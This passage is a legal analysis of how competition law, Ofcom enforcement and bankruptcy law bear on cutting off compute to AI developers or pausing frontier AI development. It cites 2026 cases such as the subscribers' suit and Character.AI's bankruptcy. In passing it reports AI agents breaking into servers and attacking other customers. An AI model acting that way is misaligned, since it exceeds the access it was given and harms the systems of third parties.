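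The Act does not list cloud hosting among its examples of supporting services, but it covers anything that facilitates the service, which seems to include the company running the service's servers. It is harder to say whether the Act covers the AI product. As passed, it regulated services where users share content and services that search the web, so a chatbot with a search function would probably fall within it, while a model in training would not.

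Ofcom finds these orders hard to get. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, explains that the regulator can apply only while a service is still breaking its duties. If the company blocks British users, Ofcom loses its grounds for an order, even though the company could unblock them later. An interim order takes nearly as much evidence as a full one, because Ofcom must show that a breach is likely and that the harm is too serious to wait for the investigation to end.

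He suggested letting Ofcom seek orders before a breach resumes and, in urgent cases, when it only suspects a breach. Because that process would still be slow and controlled by judges, he also raised the possibility of letting Ofcom give a company urgent instructions itself. Parliament would have to change the law to allow any of this.

Ofcom can already demand information from businesses that support a regulated service, as well as from the service itself, by sending them notices under the Online Safety Act, according to a law firm's article in The Legal 500, *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026). On 30 October 2026 judges in London rejected challenges by Meta, WhatsApp, X and TikTok to such notices. A cloud company that received one about a customer would now be less likely to succeed in resisting it. Ofcom has more difficulty collecting penalties. By October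 it had imposed £7 million in fines under the Act, and companies had not paid most of it, according to Mondaq's *Challenging Ofcom Under The Online Safety Act* (2026). That may make orders against suppliers more attractive to Ofcom, since a payment firm or app store with a British business has more to lose than a website run from abroad.

### The plan to make cloud companies the enforcers

In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers regularly help regulate AI by keeping records of large customers, checking what they were doing and cutting off those that broke the rules. A government would have to watch only a small number of companies. The proposal depended on a government having rules for providers to enforce, and the US had few.

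American officials were already working on a narrower version. In January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities, mainly to catch hackers who rented American servers. In 2023, President Biden added a duty to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce proposed a rule covering both in January 2024. It would also have let the department restrict or forbid accounts for certain foreign customers or countries, a power close to the enforcement role Heim and colleagues had in mind.

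Commerce had not finalised the rule when Biden left office, and Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which was the basis for the reporting duty. The November 2026 rule revives part of the idea for data centres abroad, which are expected to check whether customers have Chinese owners. Chip exporters must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Neither the 2024 proposal nor the 2026 rule was designed to make an American cloud company identify, report or stop a large training run by an American developer.

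## Competition law when suppliers refuse or companies agree to pause

Competition law rarely interferes when a cloud company drops an AI developer on its own judgment, but it is much stricter when several suppliers agree to drop one. Developers that agree with one another to pause face a similar legal risk, and in September 2026 some of their subscribers sued over an alleged agreement of this kind.

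### A supplier acting alone

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. A cloud company that drops a customer without consulting anyone has made no agreement, so only section 2 could apply to it, and that section covers only companies that have a monopoly or are dangerously close to one.

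Even a monopolist can usually choose its customers. *United States v. Colgate* (1919) concerned a soap maker that refused to supply shops selling below its suggested prices. The Supreme Court held that a company may decide whom it deals with as long as it is not trying to create or keep a monopoly. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about a phone company that had been slow to connect its rivals, the Court said it was reluctant to make exceptions because forcing a company to share what it has built discourages investment, requires judges to set prices and may help rivals collude.

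The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement, then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the rival because the company had given up sales in order to hurt a competitor. In *Trinko*, the Court placed that case "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2.

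The Ninth Circuit has since defined the exception narrowly. In a 2020 case against the chipmaker Qualcomm, it required a plaintiff to show that the supplier ended a voluntary and profitable course of dealing, that its only conceivable reason was to give up profit now in order to earn more later from weaker competition, and that the supplier still sells the same product to similar customers.

SpaceX would meet part of that test if it ended Anthropic's lease. The lease is voluntary and presumably profitable, SpaceX rents chips to other developers, and its chatbot, Grok, competes with Claude. But SpaceX could say that another tenant had offered more, or that it needed the chips to train Grok, which Musk suggested in May might happen. Either reason would probably defeat Anthropic's claim, which would be stronger if SpaceX left the chips idle.

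*Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973) helps a cut-off customer a little more. Otter Tail, an electricity company, sold power to homes in small Midwestern towns. When some of the towns wanted to run their own systems, it refused to sell them power wholesale or to carry other companies' power over its lines. The Supreme Court held the refusal illegal. In *Trinko*, the Court stressed that Otter Tail was already providing the same service to other customers, as any cloud company does.

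### The essential-facilities test

Lower courts built a broader doctrine, partly on *Otter Tail*, that a monopolist must share a facility its rivals cannot do without. Most follow a four-part test from a 1983 case against AT&T:

| What the plaintiff must prove | How it applies to compute |
|---|---|
| A monopolist controls the facility | No cloud company has a monopoly of computing capacity |
| A competitor cannot practically duplicate it | Building a data centre takes years, but renting from another supplier would also count as an alternative |
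| The monopolist has refused a competitor | Clear after a cut-off, if the supplier also sells its own models |
| Providing access is feasible | Easy to show for an existing customer, unless the supplier has promised the chips to someone else |

In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court said it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to accept or reject it. The Ninth Circuit still allows claims under the doctrine, but treats a facility as essential only if whoever controls it could eliminate competition in the downstream market. A compute supplier that serves one of several competing developers does not have that power.

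The first element is the hardest for a developer to prove. American judges usually look for a market share of around two thirds before they find a monopoly, and AWS, the largest cloud company, had only about 30% of the world market in 2025. A developer might propose a narrower market, such as Google's TPUs, arguing that its software runs poorly on anything else. Judges are wary of markets that consist of one company's product, especially when the customer knew about the lock-in before signing. Nvidia has a much larger share of AI chips than any cloud company has of computing, but after selling a chip, Nvidia depends on someone else to switch it off.

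### Suppliers that fund or compete with their customers

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all build AI models and rent out compute, so each could gain from a rival developer's trouble. The FTC studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using a power that lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The three partnerships together involved more than $20 billion of investment. *Cloud service-AI partnerships*, by Weber and Levesque, describes the staff report, which the agency published on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump returned to office.

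In return for their money, the cloud companies got equity, a share of revenue, and some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The staff warned that the partnerships could limit other companies' access to compute and engineers, make switching clouds more expensive for developers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information.

That information would matter in a dispute over a cut-off. A cloud company that knew when its customer's next training run was due could choose the most damaging moment to cut off service, and emails showing that it did so would be strong evidence of its purpose. But a cloud company that owns shares in a developer loses money when the developer does badly. The staff did not find that any company had broken the law, and the report has no legal force.

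All five commissioners voted to publish it, but the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected that the section on possible harm to competition was too speculative. Ferguson now chairs the agency, so it seems unlikely to build a case on that section alone. But he also wrote that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to big technology companies' dominance, and a cloud company that cut off a rival developer would give him a more concrete reason to act.

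Private plaintiffs have had little success so far. *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) is a proposed class action that 11 people filed in San Francisco. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the case to arbitration. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that Musk won an order in July that could lead to a hearing on his antitrust claims about Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI, but that Judge Gonzalez Rogers has been sceptical.

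### European and British rules

EU law forbids a dominant company to abuse its position, and it gives somewhat more protection to a customer who has lost a supplier. The basic rule comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a much larger publisher's nationwide home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller company, had no objective justification, and concerned a service with no actual or potential substitute.

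A developer that could rent chips elsewhere would fail that test, but the test might not apply. Enel X, an Italian energy company, asked Google to let its app for finding electric car chargers work on Android Auto, Google's system for car dashboards. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it about €102 million. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a platform need not be indispensable if the dominant company built it for other businesses to use. It is enough that the platform would make the app more attractive to consumers and that the refusal could harm competition.

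Cloud companies build data centres to rent them out, so a developer could use the Android Auto ruling to challenge a refusal from one. That would be harder with a site such as Colossus 1, which xAI built for itself. The ruling also allows refusals that protect the security or integrity of the platform, so a cloud company could still drop a developer whose agents were attacking its other customers.

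European courts are stricter about ending an existing supply than about refusing a new one. In 1974 the Court of Justice ruled against Commercial Solvents, which made the raw material for a tuberculosis drug, for cutting off an established customer after deciding to make the drug itself. An existing customer has usually invested in reliance on the supply. The supplier has also already shown that the arrangement is workable, so ordering it to continue interferes less with its business than ordering it to supply a new customer.

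All of this applies only to a dominant supplier. EU courts presume dominance at a market share of 50% and seldom find it below 40%. German law goes further and protects a company that depends on a supplier and has no reasonable alternative, which could help a start-up in Berlin with a single cloud account.

European authorities can also act before a case is over. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend new WhatsApp terms that would have shut rival AI chatbots out of the app, while it investigated whether the terms were an abuse of Meta's dominant position. The order concerned access to users, but an authority could use the same power to make a supplier keep providing compute to a developer.

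The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set out its position on cloud most fully in a July 2025 report. The report found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure and that competition was not working well. It recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set rules for how they treat customers. The report concentrated on the cost and difficulty of switching clouds and on Microsoft's software licences. A rule against unfair terminations would fall within the CMA's powers, but the report did not recommend one.

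### Suppliers that agree to cut someone off

If Google and Amazon agreed with each other to stop serving a developer, section 1 would apply even if neither was a monopolist. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959), a San Francisco appliance shop alleged that manufacturers and distributors had agreed with a larger shop next door not to supply it. The defendants replied that customers could buy the same appliances at hundreds of other shops. The Supreme Court held that a group boycott of this kind is illegal even if the victim is so small that its loss hardly affects the market.

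Since 1985 the Court has reserved that automatic rule mostly for groups that have market power or control something a competitor needs. Two of the largest cloud companies might well qualify. Even if a judge weighed the effects of their agreement instead, the companies would have to defend it by its effect on competition and could not justify it by citing danger to the public.

In 1941 the Court ruled against a guild of dress designers who refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. It held that the boycott would be illegal even if the copying was unlawful, because private companies may not join together to enforce the law themselves. Two cloud companies that agreed to drop a developer because its agents kept breaking into servers would be in much the same position.

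*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) deals directly with safety. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true. When judges weigh an agreement under section 1, they ask whether it helps or harms competition, and Congress has already decided that competition is good for the public.

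An agreement can be hard to prove because suppliers that learn of the same hacking incident may each decide independently to stop serving the developer, and similar behaviour alone does not establish a conspiracy. This was part of Parler's problem when it accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter. A developer would also need evidence such as messages between the suppliers, or a decision that made sense only if the others did the same. With that evidence, it could claim three times its losses, and a damages cap in its cloud contract might not protect the suppliers.

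### When developers agree to pause

The engineers' case is as much a problem for developers as for their suppliers. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any model that failed. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. Work would resume only after an investigation and once the model met a safety threshold. Public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor, or legislation could hold developers to the pause. They thought the shared auditor was close to the best balance of benefit and feasibility, and they named antitrust law as a main obstacle.

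In *AI Pacing Agreements*, a 2026 guide, the law firm Holland & Knight explains that a judge could treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction of output, like an agreement among factories to make less. If the agreement does nothing else, it is illegal per se, meaning that the judge will not consider any justification. If it is part of a real collaboration, the judge applies the rule of reason and weighs its effects on competition. The firm thinks a promise to slow down together would look far worse than joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable.

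Judges hesitate to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have not seen before, so a pause that followed a failed safety test might be judged more leniently. The developers would then have to show some benefit to competition. They could argue that common tests let customers compare models, or that people will buy more AI if they trust it. These arguments support shared testing better than they support a shared decision to pause.

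Alaga and Schuett suggested that developers could avoid the problem by making separate commitments to an auditor, without discussing pauses with each other. This still carries legal risk, because American judges have found conspiracies among companies that dealt only with a middleman, when each joined on the understanding that its rivals would too. Alaga and Schuett expected that developers might accept an auditor's power only if their main competitors also took part. They also suggested writing a pause into the membership rules of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the illegal rule in the engineers' case was a membership rule too.

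The paper also proposes that cloud companies could enforce pauses by changing their terms of service and restricting compute. A cloud company that adopted such terms on its own would run little competition-law risk. If developers pressed it to use them against a rival that had refused to pause, this could be a boycott. Elsewhere, the paper advises against retaliating against companies that do not join a pause.

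Governments have prosecuted agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 American carmakers settled a federal case accusing them of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. EU law expressly forbids agreements that limit "technical development", and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, AI developers would be delaying technology that they think endangers the public, but after the engineers' case an American judge could give that difference little weight.

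### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Holland & Knight, he proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety checks that a model must pass before further development, and perhaps on limits to training compute and to the use of AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day.

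Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as SpaceX's AI business is now called, in the federal court for Northern California. They claim that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than competition would require make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

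The plaintiffs accept that AI may need to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they don't object to one company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for rules or even an antitrust exemption. They object to joint action, which they call a "shortcut". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they trace the coordination to July, when senior staff at several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

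To win, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies committed themselves to a common plan. Three rival executives agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, but that is not enough, because people can share an opinion without promising to act on it, and his proposal expected help from the government. Altman's statement that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work" is stronger evidence. So is a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said three days after the essay that the company had worked on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report). But that work may have had nothing to do with the pace of development, and the plaintiffs will need internal documents to show that it did.

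They must also show that the companies slowed down because of the agreement. OpenAI paused some training in September, but it can argue that it did so because of break-ins by its own agents.

The court has not ruled on any of this. SpaceXAI tried to leave the case by asking for separate proceedings and arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in October (Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate it from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling is procedural and doesn't indicate whether the companies broke the law. If the subscribers win, the remedy would be damages and an order forbidding the companies from coordinating a slowdown, which four nonprofits want a court in the same state to impose.

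### The request for a waiver

In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The narrow waiver would cover talks about threats and test results, while the broad exemption would let companies agree on how fast to proceed, which is competition law's main concern.

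Officials of both parties were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their reactions. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Lina Khan, his predecessor, and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, both thought existing law was sufficient. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any developer with a concern, but said on 17 September that none had asked. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

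Most of the experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of anonymous answers gathered by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that regulators could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition at all. If that is right, guidance could approve joint testing but could not make a joint pause legal.

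Supporters of a change argue that legal doubt deters useful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources as work at risk. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only released ones. It reports a suggestion that antitrust concerns may limit work on unreleased models. That is possible, but the two competitors also have obvious commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from each other.

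### Lawful ways to slow down together

The safest course for a developer is to decide alone. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, which requires no agreement with a competitor. Even the subscribers accept that a company may pause by itself, but its rivals might then keep going.

Companies that stop because a federal law or order requires it have not made an agreement with each other. State law can also protect them if the state clearly authorises the restriction and actively supervises it. Informal government approval does not protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had jointly propped up petrol prices, although they said federal officials had known and approved. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September therefore gives them no immunity, though an accord about safety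 audits has little need for it.

If five companies settled the nonprofits' lawsuit by promising the nonprofits and one another to freeze development, the subscribers could also challenge the settlement as an agreement among competitors. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that settling a lawsuit does not exempt an agreement from antitrust law. If the judge ordered the freeze instead, the companies would be obeying a court rather than agreeing with one another.

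Competitors may also lobby together. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected joint efforts to persuade the government, even when the companies want a law that would hurt their rivals. The protection does not extend to a private agreement made alongside the lobbying. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had together refused to take cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. By that reasoning, developers could jointly ask Congress to impose a pause, but could not agree to pause in order to pressure Congress.

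Guidance is easier to get than legislation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Woodward said his department was considering an update for AI. The agencies had already asked for comments on general guidance about collaborations in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbours for AI safety work. A company can also describe a specific plan and ask the Justice Department whether it would sue. According to Mondaq, such guidance governs only what the agencies do. Judges may find it persuasive, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers from suing.

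The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is one of two existing statutes that offer partial protection. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. It generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, so it could cover a joint safety laboratory but probably not a pause.

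Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is closer to what the companies want. It gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the president approves for national defence, if the attorney general finds that nothing less harmful to competition would work. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so officials could argue that section 708 covers a pause meant to prevent AI attacks on power grids or hospitals. Nobody has used it to stop production, and a court might doubt that Congress meant it for that.

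Congress could remove the doubt with a new exemption. Lawfare has suggested modelling one on the exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, which would cover talks and test results but not an agreement on pace. An exemption that covered a pause would have to specify who could trigger the pause, how long it could last and whether smaller developers had to join. Congress would face much the same questions if it instead imposed a waiting period, as Amodei proposed in November. The companies would not need an exemption in that case, because each would be obeying the law separately.

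## Why a bankruptcy freeze does not stop an AI developer

The automatic stay in American bankruptcy law restrains an AI developer's creditors but leaves the developer free to train, release and serve models. When a company files for bankruptcy, section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code immediately forbids nearly everyone to sue it, seize its property or collect old debts. The stay takes effect without a judge's decision, an agency's order or a finding of danger. It would even make it harder for a compute provider to cut the developer off.

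### Who has to stop

Under the U.S. Code, a bankruptcy petition starts a freeze called a stay, whether the company or its creditors file it. The stay binds "all entities", not just creditors. They may not pursue lawsuits that they could have brought before the filing, enforce earlier judgments or take control of the company's property. A supplier that ignores the stay risks contempt and damages.

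A creditor can ask the judge for relief from the stay, commonly because its collateral is losing value and the company is doing nothing to make up for it. A lender with a claim on a developer's AI chips could make this argument, because chips lose value quickly. The developer could respond by making regular payments to cover the loss, which a House report printed with the Code suggests for property that depreciates at a fairly steady rate. If the judge does not act on a request about company property within 30 days, the stay ends for that creditor.

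A company in Chapter 11 reorganisation normally keeps operating under its existing managers, as a "debtor in possession". Sections 1107 and 1108 of the Bankruptcy Code let it run the business unless the judge orders otherwise. A judge could therefore order an AI developer to stop operating, but judges use that power to prevent further losses to creditors, and danger to the public would be an unusual reason.

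Campaigners could not easily force a healthy developer into bankruptcy. Three creditors with undisputed, unsecured claims of about $21,000 in total can file an involuntary petition under section 303, but anyone who bought a claim in order to file does not count. Until the judge decides, the company may keep operating as if nobody had filed. If the company contests the petition, the judge must normally dismiss it unless the company is generally failing to pay its debts. Anthropic, with its large cash reserves, would have little trouble getting a petition dismissed. People who file in bad faith may have to pay punitive damages.

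A financially healthy developer could not easily file for bankruptcy itself either. In 2023 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, ordered the dismissal of a bankruptcy case that a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary had filed to deal with talcum powder lawsuits, because the subsidiary was not in financial distress.

### Regulators can carry on, private plaintiffs cannot

The stay does not stop a government from enforcing its "police and regulatory power", but it does stop the government from collecting a money judgment. If OpenAI went bankrupt, Florida could still ask a judge to restrict the company's model development, and the Commerce Department could still send it an export letter. Florida could also ask the judge to set a penalty, but it would have to seek payment along with the other creditors. In 1984 the Third Circuit let Pennsylvania make a bankrupt coal company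 repair its mine sites, even though the repairs would use up money that creditors wanted.

The same exemption covers the international body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, because Congress added it by name. An international AI inspectorate would presumably need a similar amendment to qualify.

Private plaintiffs have no such exemption. If one of the five developers that the nonprofits are suing in San Francisco filed for bankruptcy, the stay would suspend the case against that company and delay the requested freeze. The nonprofits could ask the bankruptcy judge for relief from the stay. They could also bring a new case about what the company did after filing, because federal law lets people sue a debtor in possession over how it runs its business.

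### How bankruptcy law keeps suppliers in place

Many contracts, including AWS's standard terms, contain an ipso facto clause, which lets one side suspend service or terminate because the other has become insolvent. Section 365 makes most of these clauses unenforceable once a bankruptcy case has begun. The main exceptions are loans and contracts so personal that the law would not make the supplier accept a substitute customer. Intellectual property licences often fall into the second group.

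The exception for licences matters most to companies that build on other people's models. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, explains that courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can keep a licence that it could not transfer without the owner's consent. In the Ninth Circuit it cannot, even if it has no plan to transfer the licence. The paper does not cover companies that develop and serve their own models. Those companies depend mainly on chips, and the exception probably would not help a compute provider, because it matters little to the provider which paying customer rents its chips.

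The bankrupt company also chooses which contracts to keep. It can assume a contract by paying off the arrears and carrying on, or reject it, which counts as a breach and leaves the supplier with an unsecured claim for damages. In Chapter 11 it can usually wait to choose until the judge approves its reorganisation plan, but for a building lease it has 120 days, which the judge can extend by 90. Until it chooses, the supplier has to keep performing and the company has to pay for what it uses. A developer with too much compute could therefore drop its most expensive contracts and keep the rest.

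A lack of cash could stop the developer. Suppliers' new bills rank ahead of most old debts, and a supplier that goes unpaid after the filing has a strong case for cutting off service. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the American and Canadian governments lent it about $33 billion, which would pay Anthropic's compute bill for ten months at its third-quarter rate. A government could require slower development as a condition of such a loan.

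### A worked example

Suppose a developer rents a cluster for $1.25 billion a month, the price in SpaceX's first published terms with Anthropic, under a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice. The developer files for Chapter 11 on 1 March 2027 with January and February unpaid.

If the supplier had given 90 days' notice on 1 February, before the developer filed for bankruptcy, the developer would probably still lose the chips on 2 May. In 1984 the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against petrol dealers who had filed for bankruptcy after Amoco gave them 90 days' notice. The court held that bankruptcy could not extend the 90 days. The Bankruptcy Code does allow extra time to fix a default, but if the supplier has not alleged one, the developer has nothing to fix.

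If the supplier had not yet given notice that it was ending the contract, it would need the judge's permission to do so, because the contract is part of the developer's property and ending it would be an attempt to control that property. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit upheld about $5 million in damages against Codex, an electronics company that had cancelled a contract after its partner filed for bankruptcy. The judges thought Codex should have asked first, even if it had a right to cancel.

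The supplier would have a good argument for permission to give notice. Its right to leave on 90 days' notice does not depend on insolvency, so the rule against ipso facto clauses does not affect it. The developer would reply that losing the cluster would wreck its reorganisation, and a judge might therefore keep the stay in place for a while. If the judge lifted the stay on 1 April and the supplier gave notice that day, the chips would run until 30 June. By then the developer would have had four months of compute since filing, at a cost of $5 billion.

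The developer owes $2.5 billion for January and February. The supplier could not switch off the chips to collect that debt, but it could insist on payment from March onwards. To keep the contract permanently, the developer would have to pay the full $2.5 billion, and the supplier could then still leave on 90 days' notice. The developer would do better to offer part of the arrears in return for a longer commitment.

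If the contract had a fixed term ending on 31 March, it would still end on that date. The stay stops people from acting against the developer, but it does not extend a contract. The Code expressly lets a landlord take back a commercial building, such as a data centre, once the lease's stated term has expired.

### Britain, Australia and the European Union

British law restricts suppliers more tightly in one respect. Under section 233B of the Insolvency Act, which Parliament added in 2020, a supplier may not terminate because its customer has entered an insolvency procedure. It also may not use a termination right that arose before the procedure, for instance over a missed payment, or demand payment of old bills as a condition of continuing. It can terminate if the customer's administrator agrees, or if a court finds that continuing would cause it hardship. A right to terminate on notice without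 any reason seems to survive, because it does not depend on insolvency or on an earlier event. An older section of the Act already protected supplies of data storage, data processing and website hosting.

Australia has suspended ipso facto clauses since July 2018 for companies in voluntary administration and some other rescue procedures, but only in contracts made after that date. A supplier can generally still terminate over a missed payment, unlike in Britain.

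A 2019 EU directive covers companies that are restructuring to avoid insolvency. Member states must stop creditors bound by a restructuring stay from withholding or ending essential contracts solely because of unpaid debts from before the stay. A contract is essential if the business would come to a standstill without it, and an AI developer's compute contracts surely qualify. The stay can last up to four months at first and 12 months in total.

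### When the supplier files

A compute provider's bankruptcy threatens a developer more than the developer's own bankruptcy does. Either company can reject the contract between them in its own bankruptcy. The Bankruptcy Code lets a tenant stay in a building after a bankrupt landlord rejects the lease, but it gives no similar right to a company renting chips. A developer that leases its building from one company and its chips from another could therefore keep the building but lose the chips.

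Celsius, a bankrupt cryptocurrency lender, accused Core Scientific, which hosted its mining machines, of violating the stay in a dispute over power costs. Core Scientific then filed for bankruptcy itself in December 2022. Within weeks it got out of the contracts and began switching off about 37,000 of Celsius's machines. Several AI cloud companies have borrowed heavily to buy chips, so their customers also face some risk of losing service through a supplier's bankruptcy.

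### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and hoped to use the case to settle state investigations and private lawsuits together. Compute was its largest reported cost. According to Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment* (2026), it spent about $56.1 million on computing and infrastructure between January and August, or about $7 million a month, while its August revenue was $5.3 million.

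The company's announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), said that the platform "remains up and running" but would close if no buyer wanted to operate it. So the service was at risk of closing because it lost money, and the stay gave the company time to look for a buyer.

Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists what they wanted from any buyer, including better age checks, limits on minors' open-ended chats, and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. The states did not ask the judge to shut the service down. Character.AI had already restricted minors' chats, but the states pointed out that these restrictions were voluntary and a buyer could reverse them. Kentucky, the only state that had sued the company by then, was seeking to enforce its own law, the sort of case the police-power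 exemption allows.

Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule the states' objections to the rules for the sale, according to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026). But the states persuaded the court to order an independent ombudsman to review the sale of users' data, according to *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Alaska Native News, 2026).

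By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale itself. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General, 2026) says the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (Athrappully, 2026) reports two of the states' arguments. The first is that the company had told users it would not sell their information, which is open to dispute because its privacy policy allows it to disclose data when it sells its assets. The second, which does not depend on what the company promised, is that federal law requires a debtor in possession to manage its property as state law requires, so state privacy law still applies.

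The auction took place on 1 December. Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave, won the platform, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney agreed to pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to the technology. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that adults' chat histories will move with the platform, but that no accounts or data of users under 18 will. That partly meets the states' requests. Neither sale is final, because the judge will not hear them until 7 and 8 December.

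Character.AI is much smaller than a frontier developer, and none of its compute providers is known to have tried to stop serving it, so the case does not test the rules on suppliers. It does show that regulators can influence a sale, because a buyer needs approval from the judge, who can attach conditions. But the conditions the states proposed would change how the chatbots run without shutting them down.

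### Procedures that put someone else in charge

Some insolvency procedures remove a company's managers, which would give an outsider control over training and internal use as well as sales.

In Chapter 11 a judge can order the appointment of a trustee to replace managers who have been dishonest, incompetent or guilty of gross mismanagement. The trustee could cancel a training run to save money, but works for the creditors and owners, who would probably want the company to keep selling its most valuable product. Before courts could use a trustee against a solvent developer, Congress would have to let a case begin without financial distress and give the trustee a duty to protect the public.

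Liquidation under Chapter 7 comes closer to halting a developer. The business normally closes, although the judge can let a trustee run it for a short time. *AI Coding App Co. Hits Ch. 7 After Legal Challenges* (Zigterman, 2025) reports that the parent of Builder.ai, which sold AI-assisted app development, filed for Chapter 7 in June 2025. But the trustee's job is to sell what the company owns. Unless a regulator stepped in, a liquidated frontier developer's weights would probably go to the highest bidder, who could run the model again. Congress would have to order the trustee to keep or destroy the weights instead.

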